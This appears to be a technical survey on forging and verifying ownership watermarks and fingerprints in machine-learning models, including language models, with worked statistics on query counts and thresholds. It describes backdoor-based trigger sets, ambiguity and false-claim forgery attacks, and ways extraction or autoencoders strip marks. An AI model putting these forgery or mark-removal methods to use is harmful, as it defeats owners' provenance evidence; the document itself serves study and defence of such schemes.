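# How likely a forged model watermark is to pass: query counts, key lengths and detectability

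## What a model watermark proves and what counts as forging one

A model watermark is a secret behaviour or pattern that the owner of a machine-learning model places in it to show later where a copy came from. Large models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the company Mistral later confirmed that an employee of a business partner had leaked it, which settled where the model came from. When the parties disagree about a model's origin, a watermark can serve as evidence.

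An ownership dispute involves an owner, who trained and marked a model, and a suspect, who runs or distributes a model that may derive from it. A judge conducts the test or checks its result. A forger tries to pass the same test without having marked the model. The forger may be a suspect who stole a model and wants to be recognized as its owner, or a claimant who tries to claim a model that somebody else trained honestly. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call whoever brings the claim the accuser, a useful term because the judge does not know at the outset whether that person is honest.

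Passing the test shows that the suspect model agrees with the accuser's secret more often than an unrelated model should, which does not by itself prove ownership. To conclude that the suspect model derives from the accuser's, the judge also needs to know that the accuser fixed the secret before seeing the suspect model, and that competent models trained independently for the same task would not match the secret too. Forgers try to pass the test without meeting both conditions.

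### Marks in the outputs and marks in the parameters

Black-box verification uses only a model's outputs. It usually relies on a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs with assigned outputs that the owner mixes into the training data. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) assigned random classes to 100 abstract images and trained an image classifier on them together with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The marked model gave the assigned label on all 100 images. An unmarked model did so on 7, and the two were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs (93.8% and 93.4%). To test a suspect model, the verifier submits the triggers as verification queries, calculates the match rate (the share of queries that return the assigned output) and accepts the claim if that rate reaches a threshold. The rule has hardly changed since.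 *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as stolen when its accuracy on the owner's key samples exceeds a preset value.

White-box verification reads the parameters themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, placed 256 bits in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. They averaged the layer's filters into a single list of 576 numbers, *w*, and drew a secret matrix *X* with 256 rows of 576 random entries. Row *j* yields bit *j*:

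*b<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if Σ<sub>i</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

During training, an extra penalty term adjusted the weights until every bit had its intended value. Test error was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. In this scheme, the matrix is the key and the string of bits is the signature, which can encode an owner's identity. The signature need not be secret, and in these experiments it was 256 ones.

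The drawback is that verification requires the model's parameters, which a thief will not hand over unless the case has reached litigation (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*). Trigger sets can be checked through the ordinary query interface alone.

### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

Adi and colleagues formally defined trigger-set marks with three algorithms, and later work still builds on that definition. KeyGen produces a secret marking key *mk* and a public verification key *vk*. Mark takes a model and *mk* and returns a marked model. Verify takes both keys and a model and returns yes or no.

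They build these from a backdoor and a commitment. A backdoor is a hidden association between odd inputs and wrong outputs that a model learns in training. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret. The commitment scheme must be hiding, so that nobody can read the secret from the published value, and binding, so that the commitment's author cannot later open it to a different secret.

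KeyGen draws *k* trigger inputs and a wrong label for each. It then draws a fresh random string for every input and every label and uses these strings to compute 2*k* commitments. The inputs, labels and random strings make up *mk*; the commitments make up *vk*. Mark trains the backdoor into the model, either from scratch or by continuing the training of a finished one. Verify makes three checks:

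1. Every assigned label differs from the true one. Without this check a claimant could submit photographs of cats labelled "cat", and any good classifier would pass.
2. Every commitment in *vk* opens to the corresponding input or label in *mk*.
3. The model returns the assigned label on all but a small fraction ε of the triggers.

Verify requires *mk*, so whoever runs it learns the triggers and could then train them out of the model. Adi and colleagues accept this where there is a trusted judge. For other settings, they propose either embedding several trigger sets and revealing one per dispute, or using a zero-knowledge protocol in which the owner proves that the checks succeed without revealing the remaining triggers.

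*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact version, which derives 50 synthetic inputs and their random labels from a single secret key. The owner can then commit to a hash of that key before deployment.

### What the forger knows in each security game

Cryptographers define security through games, in which an honest party and an attacker with realistic computing power make a fixed sequence of moves. A scheme is secure if every such attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. Two of the games Adi and colleagues use concern forgery.

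In the game for *non-trivial ownership* the attacker moves first. The attacker knows the watermarking algorithm but nothing about the model to come, and must produce a complete key pair. The owner then trains and marks a model, and the attacker wins if Verify accepts the attacker's pair on it. The proof that this fails runs as follows. Binding stops the attacker from changing triggers or labels afterwards. If a trigger has a true label, an accurate model will usually return it, and check 1 forbids the attacker from having committed to it. If a trigger has no true label, as with an abstract image, the proof assumes that the model's answer is uniformly random over the classes, so the attacker can only guess. (The same guessing argument gives the paper its minimum size for a trigger set.)

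The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is a simplification. Real classifiers do not answer at random on strange inputs, and an attacker can look for inputs on which separately trained models tend to agree.

In the *unforgeability* game, which starts later, the attacker has the marked model and the owner's *vk*, can look up true labels, and lacks only *mk*. The attacker may alter the model or substitute another, and wins by producing a marking key that Verify accepts with the owner's original *vk*. This amounts to opening commitments that somebody else made. Adi and colleagues show that an attacker who could do this could also break the commitment scheme's binding property.

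Neither the ownership game nor the unforgeability game covers a thief who has the model, fits a new set of triggers to it and publishes a new *vk*. The attacker may not see the model in the ownership game and may not replace *vk* in the unforgeability game. Adi and colleagues handle this case with a procedural rule that *vk* must be public before anyone uses Verify, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board. The rule works only if the owner publishes before the thief can get the model. This case counts as forgery in the ordinary sense, which is passing the ownership test with a key or trigger set that was never used to mark the model. A scheme can therefore meet the formal definition of unforgeability and still be easy to forge if nobody checks when each *vk* was published.

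### Four events that look alike to a judge

In each event below, a model passes the test for someone whose mark the original owner did not put in it. The events differ in when they happen and in what the claimant knew.

| Event | When the claimant makes the key | What the claimant uses of the accused model | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental pass | At any time | Nothing | None |
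| Fitted key | After the model exists | Its parameters or outputs | None |
| Second mark | After the model exists | Its parameters | Further training |
| False claim | Before the model exists | Only its task and type of data | None |

An accidental pass occurs when an honest owner tests an independent model, one trained without the owner's model or its outputs, and enough labels happen to match. Poursiami and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 36,000 trials per dataset, on unmarked models and on marked models with unrelated keys. For handwritten digits, with a threshold of 14 matches out of 50, the rate was 0.014%, or about five trials. A published false-positive rate normally covers only accidental passes.

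A forger can fit a key to the model, whereas an honest owner draws one at random. The simplest method is to send the model arbitrary inputs, record its answers and present the list as a trigger set. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) froze the weights of a model marked with Uchida and colleagues' method and optimised a counterfeit matrix until it extracted a signature they had chosen. It matched all 256 bits after about 50 seconds, 2.5% of the time needed to train the model. To forge trigger sets, they added faint noise to ordinary images, assigned labels at random and adjusted the noise until the model gave the assigned label for every image, which took about 100 seconds. Neither attack used the training data. A random matrix is extremely unlikely to match 256 bits, but those odds don't apply to a matrix computed from the weights. Researchers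 call this an ambiguity attack because both the genuine mark and the counterfeit pass verification.

In ownership piracy, a thief trains a second mark into the stolen model. Because the mark is really in the model, it is not a forgery by the definition above, and the dispute is about whose mark came first. Adi and colleagues trained 100 new triggers into a marked model and then fine-tuned it; the original triggers survived, but the match rate on the new ones fell sharply. Poursiami and colleagues found their own models, lightweight classifiers that store one long vector per class, more vulnerable because an attacker could easily add a mark. But the attack either left the owner's mark verifiable or reduced the model's accuracy by 10 to 42 percentage points.

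Lee and colleagues suggest a simple way to settle disputes over both fitted keys and second marks, in which the judge asks each party for a working model that contains no watermark. Only the owner should have one. This is sensible, though an owner who marked the model while training it from scratch may have no unmarked version and would have to pay for another training run. The test also doesn't help against a false claim, because that accuser has trained a working model too.

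A false claim is a forgery prepared and registered before the accused model exists. *FIT-Print* (2025) divides it into three steps. The accuser generates test samples likely to work on other people's models, registers them, and later uses them to claim ownership of an independently trained model. Liu and colleagues give the accuser no access to the accused model, only data from the same distribution as its training set, and their attack still succeeds. Timestamped registration defeats a fitted key or a second mark when the owner registers first, but it gives no protection against a false claim, because the accuser really did register first. In Adi and colleagues' terms, the accuser wins the game for non-trivial ownership, and does so without guessing.

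### Fingerprints

Much of the literature on language models uses "fingerprint" for what earlier work called a watermark. According to Xu and colleagues, a fingerprint used to mean identifying behaviour that a tester finds in a model without altering it. Researchers later began training secret question-and-answer pairs into language models and called these fingerprints too. Xu and colleagues call the first kind intrinsic and the second invasive. Some authors now reserve "watermark" for signals in generated text. These signals trace a passage to its generator, which is a separate problem from tracing a model to its owner.

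Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) describe a trained-in scheme, *Chain & Hash*, in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. The owner picks ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers. For each question, a cryptographic hash of that question, the other questions and the whole answer list selects the answer the model must learn. The owner therefore cannot choose the answers one by one, and changing any question causes all the answers to be selected again. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to phrase its conclusions in private sentence structures instead of giving fixed answers, then count how many of 100 natural questions produce one of those structures. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) notes that odd question-and-answer pairs can reveal a fingerprint.

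In every case, the verifier submits secret inputs, counts the matches and compares the count with a threshold. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) stresses one practical advantage of intrinsic fingerprints, which is that they can be used on a model that has already been released or leaked, when nobody can add a watermark to it. However, such a fingerprint is itself a key fitted to a known model, often by the same kind of optimisation that Fan and colleagues used to counterfeit a key. An honest fingerprint differs from a forged one only in which model it was fitted to and when.

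### Three counts called queries, and probabilities in bits

Papers on forgery use "query" for at least three quantities. The first is *k*, the number of queries the verifier makes, which is 100 for Adi and colleagues, 50 for Poursiami and colleagues, and ten for *Chain & Hash*. The second is *M*, the number of candidate keys a forger tries. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), on models that control robots, calculates that if the verifier accepts one wrong key in a thousand, a forger guessing at random should expect to need about a thousand guesses. The third is *n*, the number of outputs an attacker may collect from the marked model before doing anything else. In *Reject and Report* (2026), on image generators, the attacker studies each image before choosing the next prompt, and gives a verdict only after *n* images.

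With the required match rate held fixed, a larger *k* normally makes an accidental pass less likely. A larger *M* gives the forger more chances, and a larger *n* gives an attacker more to learn from. Readers therefore can't interpret "secure against a thousand queries" without knowing which count is meant. A forger who has a copy of the model can also test candidate keys in private, so a limit on queries to the owner's service does not limit *M*.

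The probabilities are so small that they are easier to write in bits. A probability of 2<sup>−64</sup>, about one in 18 billion billion, is 64 bits, and one in a thousand is just under 10. Each extra bit halves the probability, and for independent events the bits add. The rarity of a test result is the probability, in bits, that a random key would do at least as well. If a forger tries about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) random keys, the protection from a 64-bit result falls by roughly 20 bits, to about 44. Rarity gives no protection against a fitted key, because that key is not random.

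The rarity of an accidental match is also easy to confuse with the length of a key or signature. In *Chain & Hash*, a guess at one hashed answer has a 1/256 chance of being right, or 8 bits, so guessing all ten has a probability of 80 bits. But Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim on two correct answers out of ten, to allow for damage to the fingerprint. Based on measurements of unmarked models, they put the chance of an accidental match at one in a thousand per question. This gives a false-positive rate of 4.48 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is a little over 14 bits, or one accidental pass in about 22,000 tests.

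## Choosing the number of queries and the threshold

An owner who sets up an ownership test chooses how many verification queries to send, *k*, and how many of the answers must match, the threshold. These choices determine how often a stolen model fails and, together with the chance match rate *p*<sub>0</sub>, how often an unmarked model passes. With *k* fixed, raising the threshold makes unmarked models pass less often but stolen models fail more often.

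### The chance that an unmarked model passes

Suppose an unmarked model gives the assigned output on each query with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, whatever it did on the others. The chance that it matches at least *m* times in *k* queries is the binomial sum

*P* = Σ<sub>j = m to k</sub> C(*k*, *j*) · *p*<sub>0</sub><sup>j</sup> · (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k − j</sup>.

Each term is the probability of exactly *j* matches. The factor *p*<sub>0</sub><sup>j</sup> is the chance that *j* particular queries match, and (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k − j</sup> is the chance that all the others fail. C(*k*, *j*) counts the ways to choose which *j* queries match. The sum starts at *m* because any count at or above the threshold passes.

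If the owner draws each label uniformly at random from *c* classes, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1/*c*. Poursiami and colleagues note that this holds however lopsided the model's answers are. For example, a digit classifier that answers 8 for every strange input agrees with a random label one time in ten. The random draw also makes the matches independent. Neither is true if the accuser picks the labels after seeing the model's answers. For free text, the tester has to measure *p*<sub>0</sub>.

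With ten classes, each match has a probability of one in ten, or 3.32 bits. For 33 matches in 40 queries, the matches contribute 109.6 bits and the seven failures add 1.1, but there are 18,643,560 ways to choose which queries match, which subtracts 24.2 bits. The terms for 34 to 40 matches hardly change the total, so the probability of at least 33 matches is 9.1 × 10<sup>−27</sup>, or 86.5 bits. Forty matches out of 40 would give 132.9 bits, so tolerating seven errors reduces the evidence by about a third.

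Papers often replace the sum with an upper bound that is easier to rearrange. With *t* for the threshold as a match rate (*m*/*k*), the Chernoff bound is

*P* ≤ 2<sup>−k·D(t‖p₀)</sup>, where *D*(*t*‖*p*<sub>0</sub>) = *t* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *t*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)).

The relative entropy *D* is the number of bits of evidence per query. The bound comes from comparing the unmarked model with an imaginary one that matches at rate *t*. The imaginary model is (*t*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>j</sup> · ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>))<sup>k − j</sup> times as likely as the unmarked model to produce a given sequence of answers with *j* matches. This factor grows with *j* and equals 2<sup>k·D</sup> at the threshold, so every passing result is at least 2<sup>k·D</sup> times as likely under the imaginary model. That model passes with probability at most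 1, so the unmarked model passes with probability at most 2<sup>−k·D</sup>.

The Hoeffding bound is simpler and looser:

*P* ≤ e<sup>−2k(t − p₀)²</sup>.

For 33 matches of 40 with ten classes, the Chernoff bound gives 83.9 bits and the Hoeffding bound 60.7, against the exact 86.5. Both err on the safe side, but the Hoeffding bound is much looser because it depends only on the gap between *t* and *p*<sub>0</sub>, not on how rare a chance match is. It gives at most 2.9 bits per query, although a match among 256 classes provides 8. A spreadsheet can compute the exact sum for any realistic *k*, so the bounds are mainly useful for planning a test and for checking other people's tests.

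Rounding can make an extra query harmful. With ten classes and a threshold of 80%, 29 queries require 24 matches, which gives 63.6 bits of evidence. Thirty queries also require 24 matches but give only 61.4 bits. The chance of detecting a genuine copy can also fall when a query is added. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) give an example in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which presents a method for checking which language model an online service runs. With a chance rate of 5%, a suspect rate of 10% and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detects the suspect 15% of the time with seven queries but 4% of the time with eight. They therefore set the budget at the smallest *k* for which *k* and every larger number of queries meet the target.

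### DAWN and its 70 triggers

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) uses the binomial sum to protect models that customers can reach only through a query interface. A thief can copy such a model by extraction, which means sending it many inputs and training a surrogate model on the answers. The owner does not control the surrogate's training, so cannot train a mark into it directly. DAWN instead returns wrong answers to under 0.5% of each client's queries. A model trained on the client's answers learns the wrong ones too, and these queries and their wrong answers serve as the trigger set.

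For every input, DAWN computes a 256-bit hash with a secret key. It falsifies the answer when the first half of the hash, read as a number, falls below a set fraction of the possible range. It then uses the second half to shuffle the model's highest class probabilities, which produces the wrong answer. The same input always gets the same answer, so a client learns nothing by repeating a query. The owner publishes commitments to the model and to each client's trigger set, so a successful test also shows which client made the copy. The judge checks the commitments, queries the suspect model and confirms that the owner's model disagrees with every assigned label.

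The test passes if the share of mismatches is below a tolerated error rate *e*. Szyller and colleagues write the chance of an accidental pass by counting mismatches instead of matches:

*P* = Σ<sub>i = 0 to ⌊ek⌋</sub> C(*k*, *i*) · ((*c* − 1)/*c*)<sup>i</sup> · (1/*c*)<sup>k − i</sup>.

This is the same binomial sum with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1/*c*. For a model with 256 classes, they suggest tolerating 80% errors and put the chance of an accidental pass with 70 triggers below 2<sup>−64</sup>. That is correct, since allowing at most 56 mismatches requires at least 14 matches, and the sum comes to 2<sup>−64.8</sup>. A 20% match rate is strong evidence here because an unmarked model would average only about a quarter of a match in 70 triggers.

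The formula differs slightly from the stated rule. The rule requires the mismatch share to be strictly below 80%, so exactly 56 mismatches should fail, but the sum counts them as a pass. Under the strict rule, the test needs 15 matches and the probability drops to 2<sup>−70.9</sup>. Requiring one more or one fewer match changes the probability by six bits here, so a written protocol should state the required count, not only a percentage.

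In this scheme, the number of queries the thief sends limits *k*. At a falsification rate of 0.5%, a client must send 14,000 queries before the owner has 70 triggers. A higher rate would require fewer queries but give honest customers more wrong answers.

### The minimum size of a trigger set

Adi and colleagues wanted a simple rule for how many triggers an owner needs. They assume a dishonest party who guesses labels at random and must get a share 1 − *e* of them right, and they want this to happen with a probability of at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. Citing Hoeffding's inequality, they state that the size of the trigger set must exceed

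*n* ln 2 / (1/*c* + *e* − 1).

The formula is the same in the preprint and the conference version, and it cannot be right. Its denominator is negative whenever *e* is below 1 − 1/*c*. Every useful setting is in that range, because a larger tolerance would let an average unmarked model pass. With ten classes, 10% tolerated errors and a target of 128 bits, the formula gives a lower bound of −111 triggers.

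The correct version follows in two steps. The threshold is *t* = 1 − *e* and the chance rate is 1/*c*, so Hoeffding's bound on the guesser's success is e<sup>−2k(1 − e − 1/c)²</sup>. Setting this to at most 2<sup>−n</sup> and taking logarithms gives

*k* ≥ *n* ln 2 / (2(1 − *e* − 1/*c*)<sup>2</sup>).

For the same example, the answer is 70 triggers. The printed formula has the wrong sign and lacks the square and the factor of 2, so dropping the minus sign does not fix it. For a two-class model with 20% tolerated errors and a target of 128 bits, the formula without the minus sign gives 296 triggers, which would provide about 86 bits. The corrected formula gives 493.

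The slip does not undermine Adi and colleagues' experiments. With 100 triggers and ten classes, 66 matches already give more than 128 bits of security, and their marked models matched on all 100.

### Bits per query

Dividing the number of bits wanted by *D*(*t*‖*p*<sub>0</sub>) gives a number of queries that is always enough. The table lists this number for labels drawn at random from 2, 10 and 256 classes.

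| Classes | Threshold | Bits per query | Queries for 64 bits | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.278 | 231 | 461 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.029 | 2,204 | 4,407 |
| 10 | 100% | 3.32 | 20 | 39 |
| 10 | 80% | 1.97 | 33 | 66 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.08 | 60 | 119 |
| 256 | 100% | 8.00 | 8 | 16 |
| 256 | 80% | 5.68 | 12 | 23 |
| 256 | 60% | 3.83 | 17 | 34 |

The exact sum usually saves a few queries over the Chernoff bound. For ten classes, a threshold of 80% and 64 bits, it reduces the number from 33 to 31. The corrected Hoeffding formula gives 46 for the same case. With 256 classes it gives 35, compared with 12 from the Chernoff bound, but with two classes the results are close (247 and 231).

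Two-class models, such as spam filters, need many more queries. A match gives at most one bit of evidence, since a coin flip would produce it half the time. The threshold is also close to the chance rate. At a threshold of 60%, an unmarked model would pass with only a fifth more matches than it would get by chance. Near the chance rate, halving the gap between the two quadruples the number of queries needed. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 60% roughly doubles the number of queries with 256 classes but multiplies it by 34 with two. The owner of a two-class model must therefore either keep the mark nearly intact or train the model on thousands of triggers, and Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy drops if the trigger set grows too large.

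Published tests often require much less than 64 bits. Poursiami and colleagues use 50 queries and accept a one-in-a-thousand risk, about 10 bits. This requires 18 matches with six classes, 14 with ten and 8 with 26. Because the number of matches must be a whole number, the calculated risks are below the limit, at 0.077%, 0.029% and 0.061%. The rates they measured on unrelated keys were close to these.

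A test with a 10-bit threshold can produce much more than 10 bits of evidence. If a ten-class model returns 48 of 50 assigned labels, the rarity of that result is about 149 bits, so a judge learns more from the count than from being told only that the model passed. But the owner needs to fix the threshold before the test, because an owner who has already seen the count can always choose a threshold that the model passes.

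### Stolen models that fail the test

The calculations so far concern innocent models, but a test can also make the opposite error, a missed detection, in which a stolen copy fails because its mark has faded. If the copy still gives the assigned output with probability *q* on each query, the chance of missing it is the probability of at most *m* − 1 matches. This is the same binomial sum with *q* in place of *p*<sub>0</sub>, taken over counts from 0 to *m* − 1 instead of from *m* upward. A useful threshold, as a fraction of the queries, lies between *p*<sub>0</sub> and *q*. The next table shows the trade-off between the two errors for 50 queries and ten classes.

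| Matches required out of 50 | Evidence against an accidental pass | Missed if 60% of the mark survives | Missed if 40% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 bits | about 1 in a million | 2.8% |
| 20 | 25 bits | 0.14% | 45% |
| 25 | 40 bits | 5.7% | 90% |
| 32 | 65 bits | 66% | 99.95% |

"Survives" means that the copy still returns that share of the assigned labels. More queries reduce both errors at once. With 100 queries, a threshold of 46 matches also gives 65 bits, and the chance of missing a copy that returns 60% of the assigned labels falls from 66% to about 0.2%.

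A marked model's match rate can realistically fall to about 60% after further training. *DNF* (2026) reports that its scheme for marking language models started with a match rate of 100% on three models. Further training on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, reduced the rate to between 62% and 76%, while training on another set, UltraChat, reduced it to between 86% and 91%. An owner who required a match rate of 80% would have identified the copies trained on UltraChat but probably missed those trained on Dolly.

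In Poursiami and colleagues' tests, the number of matches a stolen classifier kept depended on what the thief did to it. Their two better-performing types of classifier kept at least 42 of 50 matches on average when the thief only continued training. When the thief averaged the stolen class vectors with new ones built from clean data, the average on one clothing-image dataset fell to about 21 for the first type and 11 for the second. At a threshold of 14, every copy of the first type passed, as did two of three copies of the second. A copy with 21 matches would fail at the threshold of 32 needed for 65 bits. They also ran the first type on a chip with too little voltage and too fast a clock. In one setting, classification errors rose by up to 22 percentage points and the match counts averaged 25 to 41, which still passed their test.

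Extraction is different because it can remove the mark altogether. Poursiami and colleagues' triggers are synthetic patterns that a thief has no reason to submit, so a surrogate trained on the model's answers to ordinary inputs is never trained on them. The surrogates all failed the watermark test, averaging between 3 and 9 matches out of 50. Guessing gives about the same result, so changing the threshold can't fix this. DAWN avoids the problem by taking its triggers from the thief's own queries. Szyller and colleagues embedded 250 triggers in surrogate models and, with ordinary training, often found match rates close to 100%.

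Later attacks did better against DAWN. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a match rate of 49% in surrogates trained on DAWN's answers to small photographs in ten classes. When the thief averaged predictions over several altered copies of each input, the rate fell to 6%, no better than guessing.

They also calculate how many queries a faded mark requires when the tester wants to limit both errors, using a standard formula for comparing two averages:

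*N* = 2(*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup>.

Here α is the permitted rate of false accusations, β is the permitted rate of missed detections, and the *z* values are the matching points on the normal curve. They set *d* to the surviving match rate. For α = 10<sup>−4</sup>, β = 1% and a surviving rate of 10%, the formula gives 7,730 queries. For a classifier of 200 bird species, they list 590 queries for their own scheme, whose lowest match rate under attack was 25.6%, and 6.7 million for DAWN, whose lowest was 0.24%. (The listed counts leave out the factor of 2.)

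These numbers are far too high for a trigger set with many classes. The formula measures *d* in standard deviations, so inserting the raw match rate assumes a standard deviation of 1, but a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most one half. It also ignores how rare chance matches are. If an unmarked model matches on one query in 200 and the copy on one in ten, the exact binomial test meets both of the limits above with about 130 queries and a threshold of six matches. The figure of 6.7 million is also misleading because it assumes a match rate of 0.24%, which is below the 0.5% that guessing among 200 classes would produce.

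A service can also suppress a mark that is still fully present in the model. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) describes a service that passes queries through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. If a trigger is a picture of a dog with a logo added and its assigned label is "cat", the autoencoder removes the logo and the model outputs "dog". To counter this, Namba and Sakuma use unaltered training images as triggers and change only the labels, which the service never receives.

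Owners usually cannot know how much a thief will damage the mark, but they can measure *q* after the treatments they expect, such as further training, and set the threshold from the worst result they want to catch. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), on networks that process graphs, moves the threshold one and two steps above and below its nominal 94 and, as expected, finds more false matches at the lower thresholds and more missed detections at the higher ones. The nominal value was fixed before any attack, because a threshold tuned on the attacked models would make the detection rate look better than an owner could expect in a new case.

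### Small budgets and many suspects

Ownership tests have to work with few queries. Namba and Sakuma explained early on that an owner looking for illegal copies must check many prediction services, and that sending many queries to each is undesirable. They therefore judge a scheme by how well it separates marked from unmarked models with few queries. Query budgets for language models are still small. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses 20 queries per protected model and notes that more would reduce the variance but cost more. Sun and colleagues send 100 queries and require 22 matches. They derive this low threshold from an upper limit on the chance match rate.

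Checking many services also weakens each result. At 14 matches out of 50, an owner who tests 10,000 unrelated ten-class services should expect about three accidental passes. To keep the overall risk at the level of a single test, the owner needs log<sub>2</sub>(10,000), or about 13, more bits of evidence per service. (A forger who tries many keys against one model gains in the same way.) To save queries, the owner can screen every service with a short test, then retest the few that pass using fresh triggers and base the claim on the second test alone. The second test is then an ordinary one with a known error rate, and the screening doesn't have to be very reliable.

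Repeating a failed test until it succeeds makes a false pass more likely. Running ten separate batches of 50 triggers raises the chance that an unmarked model passes at least once from 0.029% to nearly 0.29%, so the judge needs to know about all ten batches.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Fixing the number of queries in advance wastes queries on easy cases. An undamaged copy of a ten-class model passes 64 bits after 20 matches in a row, and further queries only confirm the result. But the tester can't simply recalculate the binomial probability after each answer and stop when it looks small enough. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) pushes the false-alarm rate well above its nominal level, since each check is another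 opportunity for a false alarm.

An e-process avoids this. It works like a gambler's capital in a fair game. The tester starts with 1 and chooses *q*, the match rate expected from a stolen copy. A match multiplies the capital by *q*/*p*<sub>0</sub>, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>). If the model is unmarked, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to α. The tester can therefore check the capital after every answer and stop when it reaches 2<sup>64</sup>, with 64 bits of protection. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to marks in generated text, and *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses the same stopping rule on a growing stream of text.

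The same arithmetic applies to trigger sets. With ten classes and *q* = 60%, a match multiplies the capital by 6, a gain of 2.58 bits, and a failure loses 1.17 bits. An undamaged copy reaches 64 bits after 25 queries. A copy that matches 60% of the time gains 1.08 bits per query on average and needs about 60 queries, compared with the 100 that the fixed test above used to make a miss unlikely. An unmarked model loses 0.79 bits per query on average. The tester may stop testing a model at any point, but risks abandoning a real copy after a bad start.

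A poor guess for *q* weakens the test. With the bets above, the tester loses capital on average if a copy matches less than 31% of the time, even if it matches at three times the chance rate. The tester may lower *q* based on earlier answers, as long as each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives. Some power is still lost whatever the choice of *q*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that a test valid at every stopping time cannot be more powerful at a given sample size than the best test designed for that size.

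Zhang and colleagues measured query counts and false alarms in their audits of online services, allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% and at most 200 queries. They compared an e-process with a sequential probability ratio test, an older method that also accumulates a likelihood ratio and stops once it is decisive. When a service secretly sent 30% of its requests to another model, the e-process needed an average of about 28 queries to detect a smaller or larger model from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated one. When the service replaced the model completely, the averages fell to 8 and 17. False alarms occurred in 0.45% of honest runs with the e-process and 2.35% with the ratio test. When only the sampling temperature differed, the e-process almost always used all 200 queries without reaching a decision.

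Zhang and colleagues still prefer to fix the budget in advance for their own audits, because a client can then price the audit and contest it before it starts. For an ownership claim, stopping early also keeps the unused triggers secret, so they can be used in another dispute.

A sequential test also lets a dishonest accuser gain an advantage by choosing the order of the triggers. An unmarked ten-class model matches about 25 of 250 random labels by chance. An accuser who has queried the model privately can put those 25 triggers first, and the test's capital then passes 2<sup>64</sup> before the first failure. The order has no effect on a fixed test that counts all 250. To prevent this manipulation, the commitment must fix the order of the triggers as well as their content, or the judge must shuffle them.

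## Estimating how often an unmarked model matches

The calculations in the previous section mostly used a chance match rate, *p*<sub>0</sub>, of 1/*c*. This assumes that the labels are drawn at random and that the triggers, such as noise or abstract images, have no true class. If the triggers are ordinary photographs with random wrong labels, a good classifier usually gives the true label and so matches less often. With ten classes and 95% accuracy, the rate is about 0.6%. If the owner instead picks plausible wrong labels by hand, such as "wolf" for a husky, the classifier can match far more often.

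### Using a classifier's actual class probabilities

Once the labels are fixed, the chance of a match on a given trigger is the probability that the model answers with that trigger's label. These probabilities can differ greatly between labels. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10 million random inputs to a ten-class image classifier. One class received 99.6% of them and five classes received none. In a 100-class classifier, one class received 94% of the inputs and 49 received none.

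ChainMarks derives noise-like triggers from a hash chain and takes their labels from the digits of the owner's digital signature. To set the threshold, Choi and colleagues estimate the class probabilities in two phases. They first count how often each class occurs among random inputs. Some classes never occur, and estimating their probability as zero would make a match there look impossible. They therefore generate more random inputs until one falls into any of the missing classes, and repeat this 50 times. For the 100-class model, each repetition took 11.5 million further inputs on average, so the 49 missing classes have a combined probability of about 8.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

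The number of matches then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, a version of the binomial that allows a different probability for each query. Choi and colleagues approximate it with a normal curve. For the ten-class model, they conclude that requiring 14 matches out of 100 keeps the chance of a false pass below 10<sup>−7</sup>. With the ordinary binomial sum and *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1/10, the threshold would be 29.

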